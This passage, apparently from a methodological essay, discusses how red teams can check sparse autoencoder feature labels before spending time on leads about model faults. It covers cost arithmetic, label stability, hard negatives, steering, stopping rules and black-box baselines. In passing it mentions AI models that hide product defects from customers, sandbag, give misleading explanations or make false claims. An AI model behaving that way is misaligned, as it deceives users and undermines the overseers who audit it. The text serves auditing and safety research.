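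A tester can raise the base rate by shortening the list of features before reading any labels. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which investigated why GPT-4o became broadly malicious after training on narrow sets of bad advice. From an SAE with 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activations had risen most after the training. They steered the model with each one and kept the ten that controlled the misbehaviour most strongly. They interpreted those ten only after selecting them, using top-activating passages and the words each feature promotes. Labels played no part in the selection, so a wrong label could not have sent them after the wrong feature. But the method needs a known behaviour to measure, so it is better suited to explaining a fault than to finding one.

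Statistics can also shorten the list. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) uses a method called knockoffs, which gives each feature an artificial twin with similar statistical properties but no link to the outcome. The method keeps a feature only if it is clearly more predictive of the outcome than its twin. This can limit the expected share of false discoveries to, for example, 10%, while accounting for the large number of features tested. The method needs examples that people have already sorted by the behaviour in question, and a "discovery" is a feature that helps predict how those examples were sorted. A feature that reliably separates deceptive text from honest text would therefore pass even if the model never deceives anyone.

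### Six checks and what they cost

The half-hour check in the example could consist of several smaller ones. The order below runs roughly from cheapest to dearest in the tester's time:

| Check | Error it can catch | Known cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read weak activations | The label fits only the strongest examples | About a minute per expert judgement in DECODE | Label studies |
| Try a second corpus | The label fits only one kind of text | Not published | Neuron and label studies |
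| Test hard negatives | The label is too broad | $0.39 to $1.70 for an agent to investigate a feature | Label studies |
| Compare independent labellers | One labelling model made a mistake | About 0.02 cents per extra label | Weak |
| Steer or attribute | The feature does not affect the output as expected | One backward pass per prompt for attribution | Studies of model outputs |
| Run a short behavioural probe | The model does not show the behaviour | Not published | Reasoned proposal |

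The evidence is about whether the checks expose errors. Nobody has measured how many hours a check saves a red team or what share of real leads it would discard.

If the checks make their errors independently, the tester spends the least time by running them in order of the time each takes divided by the share of leads it rejects, lowest first. Suppose a ten-minute check rejects 30% of leads and a one-hour check rejects 60%. The ratios are 33 and 100 minutes, so the ten-minute check should go first, and the pair takes an average of 52 minutes per lead instead of 64 in the reverse order. A quicker check should go later if it rejects too few leads. For example, a five-minute check that rejects only 2% has a ratio of 250 minutes and should come after the one-hour check.

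### Reading more than the strongest passages

To check weak activations, a tester can sort the passages that activate a feature into four equal groups by strength and read a few from each. Delisle and Tan use a similar method to write labels. They give their explainer up to ten of the strongest passages and five from each quarter of the range, then test the label on passages from separate articles. Parkhamchuk and Payne found that this kind of variety stopped their labelling agent from focusing too narrowly on patterns that appear only at the highest activations.

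The tester can also write a few sentences that fit the label and see whether the feature responds. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two cases in which it did not. Neuronpedia had labelled one feature as web development instructions, but it responded to code in the programming language Dart. A baseline label for the other was "third-person singular verbs", but the real trigger was the word "Hates" in film titles. The paper promotes a rival labelling method, so these cases do not indicate how common such errors are.

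A feature can fail to activate because of how the test sentences are written, even if its label is right. Tian and colleagues found eight features with label scores above 0.9 that never activated on new passages written to resemble the features' own examples. Three of the eight may have failed because the new passages began with the trigger text. A tester should therefore try putting some ordinary text in front of the trigger before rejecting the label.

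Skipping the reading and dropping leads whose labels have low scores would discard good features. Tian and colleagues also looked at a sample of features with high sensitivity and label scores of 0.6 or lower, and most seemed to have a clear meaning.

### What a second corpus can and cannot settle

Checking a label against a second corpus can show that it fits only one kind of text. Some BERT neurons, for example, seemed to represent song titles in one corpus and historical dates in another. For red-teaming, the most useful second corpus is probably one that resembles the conversations being tested, such as transcripts of AI agents at work.

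The tester should compare the passages themselves and not just the label's scores, which vary a great deal for no good reason. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, relabelled and rescored the same features under different conditions, using SAEs for two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They measured consistency with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features:

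$$\mathrm{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Values below 0.5 count as poor. For detection scores, the results were:

| What changed | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The corpus | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| The random draw of passages from one corpus | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| The model that wrote the label | 0.75 | 0.85 |

Some features may really behave differently in different corpora, but consistency was also poor between two collections of general web text and between random draws from the same collection. On three of the team's four measures, the ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with those in another about as much as they would by chance. A tester who starts with the leads that have the best-scoring labels may be choosing almost at random.

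The corpora were small, with 10,000 passages of 32 tokens each, and larger ones might give steadier scores. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest a Stability Check, in which researchers repeat the scoring with several random draws and distrust the ranking if the top features keep changing. The check is meant for comparing SAEs, but a red team could run it once on its own labels before using them to rank leads.

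### Revising labels with hard negatives

Labels that are too broad but still score well have been a known problem since at least *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) informally tested how common they are. Language models turned some labels into search patterns, and the researchers compared the text each pattern matched with the text that activated the feature. About half of the labels were almost perfect, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. The method is quick but works only for labels about wording, since no search pattern can find every text in which someone hides a defect.

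Hard negatives also work for meanings. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) choose hard negatives that are similar to a feature's activating examples and use them to falsify the label. Their explainer then refines the label in steps, using a branching tree to explore alternatives. The label has separate components, so it can describe a feature with several meanings. They report that the tree-based refinement and the separate components both improved the labels. For the invented feature "hiding information from the user", the method might find a tense spy scene that activates it, a customer service chat about a hidden fee that does not, and a confidentiality clause that activates it weakly. The revised label could then be "spy fiction; also confidentiality clauses", and the tester would have little reason to plan sixty conversations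 in a shop.

Delisle and Tan look for hard negatives another way, by taking passages on which the feature is inactive but a feature with a similar direction is active. Kim and colleagues note that checks on single features miss absorption, which this method might help detect. If such a passage fits the label perfectly, either the label is too broad or the neighbouring feature has absorbed part of the concept. The tester should then examine both features before concluding anything from the first one being inactive.

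An AI agent can do much of this work. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent wrote test sentences that included matched pairs differing in one element and edge cases meant to break the label. A full investigation cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature. At that rate, the 107 leads in the example would cost between $42 and $182, whereas a person would need more than 53 hours to check them. Investigating all 34 million features of an SAE the size of the largest one that Templeton and colleagues trained would cost between $13 million and $58 million, so the agent makes sense only for features that the tester has already shortlisted. These prices are for Claude Haiku 4.5 and a small model, Gemma 2 2B. It is unknown whether the agent would pass 90% of real leads and 20% of false ones, as the check in the example does.

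### When two labellers agree

A second labelling model can catch a mistake that only the first one made. Delisle and Tan had a model from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Mistral write labels and test each other's. This also prevents a model from doing well simply because it is interpreting its own phrasing.

Agreement between two models that read the same passages is weak evidence that their label is right. If both see only the spy stories, both may write "hiding information". Results from van der Ben and colleagues suggest that the choice of passages matters more than the choice of model, at least for detection scores. They also found that labels from different conditions could have very similar wording but widely varying scores. It would be better to give each model a different random set of passages and read further wherever their labels differ, though no study has tested this proposal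 on red-teaming leads.

### Steering, attribution and a short probe

The checks so far can miss the role of features that are mainly about the model's output. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that these make up about 15% of the features they examined.

In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove that even perfect knowledge of how a feature's activity varies with the output on natural prompts does not, in general, determine what changing the feature will do, because the change may push the model into a state that no natural prompt produces. In one example, Gemma 2 9B completed a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey. Removing the feature ranked first on observational evidence barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it from 34.9% to 40.3%. The team picked this example after seeing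 the results, but it is consistent with the overall figures.

Attribution, which needs one backward pass per prompt to calculate the gradient, is much more accurate than a simple linear fit between a feature's activity and the output. Across four combinations of model and SAE, attribution correctly predicted whether removing a feature would raise or lower the answer's probability in 91% to 97% of cases where removal had any effect. The linear fit was right in only 17% to 35%. Part of that gap may arise because the linear fit uses only the last token, and so predicts no change for features inactive there.

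A tester who has or writes an example of the bad reply can use attribution to choose which features to test with steering, which is slower. A lead only has to point to the right situation, so attribution is better for rejecting a claim about causes than for dismissing a lead.

The last check, a small version of the real test, is the only one of the six that measures the behaviour itself. It might use ten shop conversations instead of sixty. If the model hides the defect in a third of conversations, a test of ten will miss the problem less than 2% of the time. If it does so in one conversation in twenty, the test will miss it 60% of the time. After ten clean conversations, a tester can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 26%; after sixty, the limit is about 5%. A small test is therefore likely to catch common faults but can easily miss rare ones, so the tester should decide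 beforehand which kind would matter.

If an automated system can run the probe in a few minutes, the tester may not need the other checks. In the example, reducing the time per lead from eight hours to one would reduce the time per find from 107 hours to 13 without any check. The label checks are most useful when the behavioural test is slow, as it is for faults that appear only in long agent sessions or that need an expert to judge.

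### Time limits and stopping rules

A lead that passes the checks can still take too much time. After the half-hour check, about 27% of the leads in the example are real. Suppose that four out of five real leads show some sign of the fault within three hours. If a lead has shown nothing by then, the chance that it is real drops to about 7%, and continuing with such leads for the remaining five hours each would take about 74 hours per find. That is worse than untargeted testing, so the tester should stop at three hours.

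The answer is different if real leads are as likely to produce a finding in the last hour as in the first. After three empty hours, the lead still has a 19% chance of being real, and continuing takes only about 27 hours per finding. So the right limit depends on how quickly real leads tend to produce findings, which a team can learn only from its own records.

Some indirect evidence supports stopping rules. In several runs, Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent found a correct label partway through, kept refining it and finished with a worse one. It also got stuck on bad hypotheses when it should have started again. The runs used between 60,000 and 350,000 tokens, and the agent lost track of early findings. Giving it a tool to save observations and retrieve them before writing the final label improved the results.

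Before they start, human testers could write down what result would end the investigation. In the shop test, they might stop if the model omits the defect no more often when the shop has a reason to hide it than when the shop has no such reason. Otherwise, a tester who expects deception may reinterpret each negative result as a sign of better concealment, much as an agent in the sandbagging game treated a score near 50% as suspicious. Both this stopping rule and a fixed time limit are proposals based on reasoning. Wang and colleagues counted each of their medical auditor's requests for internal evidence as two turns, but they did not test whether this made the auditor more selective.

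### Reserving time and recording dropped leads

Time limits reduce the loss from false leads but do not help testers find behaviours that no label points to. In the example, the tester never flags two of the ten features that reflect real problems, and other problems may have no feature at all. A team can reduce the risk of missing these problems by setting aside part of its budget for untargeted testing before anyone reads the labels. Ideally, the people doing this testing would not see the labels, so that the same suspicions do not shape both parts of the work.

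*AuditBench* gives the idea some support, since its transcript summaries raised the agents' success on one behaviour and lowered it on another by almost as much. But no study has tested a reserved share or shown how large it should be.

The reserved time would also provide an estimate of $u$, but slowly. A team that reserves 40 of its 200 hours can expect about 0.67 finds at 60 hours per find, and has about a 50% chance of finding nothing. Even ten finds, which would take about 600 hours, would leave the estimate uncertain by roughly a third. Teams would need to combine records from many projects to say with any confidence whether leads beat untargeted testing.

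A log of dropped leads would help with both estimates. It could record each lead's label, the check that ended it, the hours spent and the reason for stopping. Reinvestigating a random sample of dropped leads would take too long. In the example, about 80 leads fail the check and on average only 0.8 of them is real, so ten full investigations would take 80 hours and find an average of 0.1 real problems. It would be quicker to search the log whenever the team finds a fault by other means. If the team had dropped a lead to that fault, the entry would show which check was wrong. The deception probe's high score on Cedar in the sandbagging game was a lead of this kind.

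### Are false leads acceptable when the aim is discovery?

Some researchers think wrong labels matter much less than this arithmetic suggests. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue that SAEs do badly at detecting or steering with a known concept, but do well at listing concepts that nobody had thought of. In one study they discuss, an SAE generated hypotheses about what makes people click on news headlines. More of its hypotheses were statistically significant than those from methods without an SAE, and people rated them as more helpful. The paper argues that an unreliable feature does little harm in this kind of work because researchers can test each hypothesis afterwards and catch the error.

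That works well for headlines because the data already include the number of clicks, so testing a hypothesis takes only a short calculation. A red-teamer may need a day of new conversations to test each hypothesis. The argument is strongest where the behavioural test is quick. It applies only to false leads, because a later test cannot reveal a behaviour that nobody thought to test.

The distinction is also an argument against the usual way of using labels in red-teaming. A tester who searches the labels for "deception" starts from a known concept, and SAEs do worse on that kind of task. Looking at which features are active in a strange conversation, and noticing an unexpected one, is much closer to discovery. Templeton and colleagues worked this way when they traced Claude's false claim about forgetting a word to a feature for internal conflict.

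Google DeepMind's experience fits the distinction fairly well. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised by unfamiliar jailbreaks. A linear classifier on the model's activations was nearly perfect, and classifiers built from one or a few SAE features did worse. But the SAE features helped the team quickly find accidental differences in the training data, such as prompts that ended in brackets. The team thinks it could probably have found these without an SAE, given more time. It moved most of its effort to other research but still expects SAEs to be useful for exploring mysterious failures.

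In the discussion that followed, the researcher Sam Marks argued that if interpretability will ever be useful, even vague and approximate interpretability should be useful already. On that view, a tester can tolerate many faulty labels. But Marks attributed only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to finding problems nobody anticipated, and more to overseeing a model's reasoning where suitable data are unavailable. Another participant doubted that SAEs were better at generating hypotheses than black-box methods, which need no expensive training beforehand.

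Some of the poor results on known concepts may be due to bad labels. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that SAE steering did about as well as a standard method of retraining the model once the researchers chose features using a labelling method other than Neuronpedia's. If bad labels are part of the cause, better ones would help with known concepts as well as with discovery.

### Do simple baselines find as much?

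The value of leads depends on what the tester could find without them, and good black-box methods are a harder baseline to beat than random prompts. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared two ways of finding differences between models, using replies to the same 1,000 prompts from real users. In the simpler method, a language model listed the differences between each pair of replies, and the system grouped them into hypotheses. In the SAE method, Llama 3.3 70B processed the replies, and the system looked for features that were active more often on one model's replies than on the other's. A language model then relabelled those features, using both activating and non-activating examples.

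The two methods produced hypotheses of similar accuracy on new prompts. A judge usually accepted a larger share of the simpler method's hypotheses on the data that had produced them, which suggests that the simpler method generated fewer false leads. Its hypotheses were also easier to act on. Both methods detected that a preview version of Gemini used more tables, but the SAE method described this as more pipe and hyphen characters. For a model trained to give risky financial advice, the simpler method described advice that was "unethical, dangerous, or harmful", while one SAE hypothesis concerned connecting words in sentences that encouraged harmful actions. Only the simpler method detected that this model's replies had shrunk from about 496 tokens to 68. The SAE method described an increase in Gemini's mathematical notation more explicitly.

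This comparison tests SAEs as a way to analyse text. Neither method examined the internals of the models being compared, so the results don't show what a tester could learn from a model's own activations. Both methods missed the planted behaviour in a version of Gemma 2 9B that assumed its user was female. The assumption never appeared openly in the replies to these prompts, and Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals might have revealed it.

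*Pando* (2026) addresses this question more directly, using test models that gave honest explanations of their decisions, misleading ones or none. Every method received the same questions and answers. When the explanations were honest, prompting the model did at least as well as every white-box method. When they were misleading or absent, internal evidence helped, particularly attribution, but most white-box methods still failed.

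SAEs can also be cheaper to use. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that annotating every text in a large collection with a language model is expensive, and that the results can change with the wording of the prompt. An SAE processes each text once, and researchers can then search the same features for many patterns. A team with millions of transcripts might reasonably use features to decide which ones to read, even if a language model would judge each transcript better.

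For a red team with a few weeks and a model whose replies explain its behaviour fairly openly, these results favour starting with black-box methods. In the invented example, checked leads took 37 hours per find, so a black-box method that found a problem every 30 hours would be a better use of time. If the model's replies don't reveal a problem, however, the black-box rate for finding it could be close to zero, and even a time-consuming lead might be worth following.
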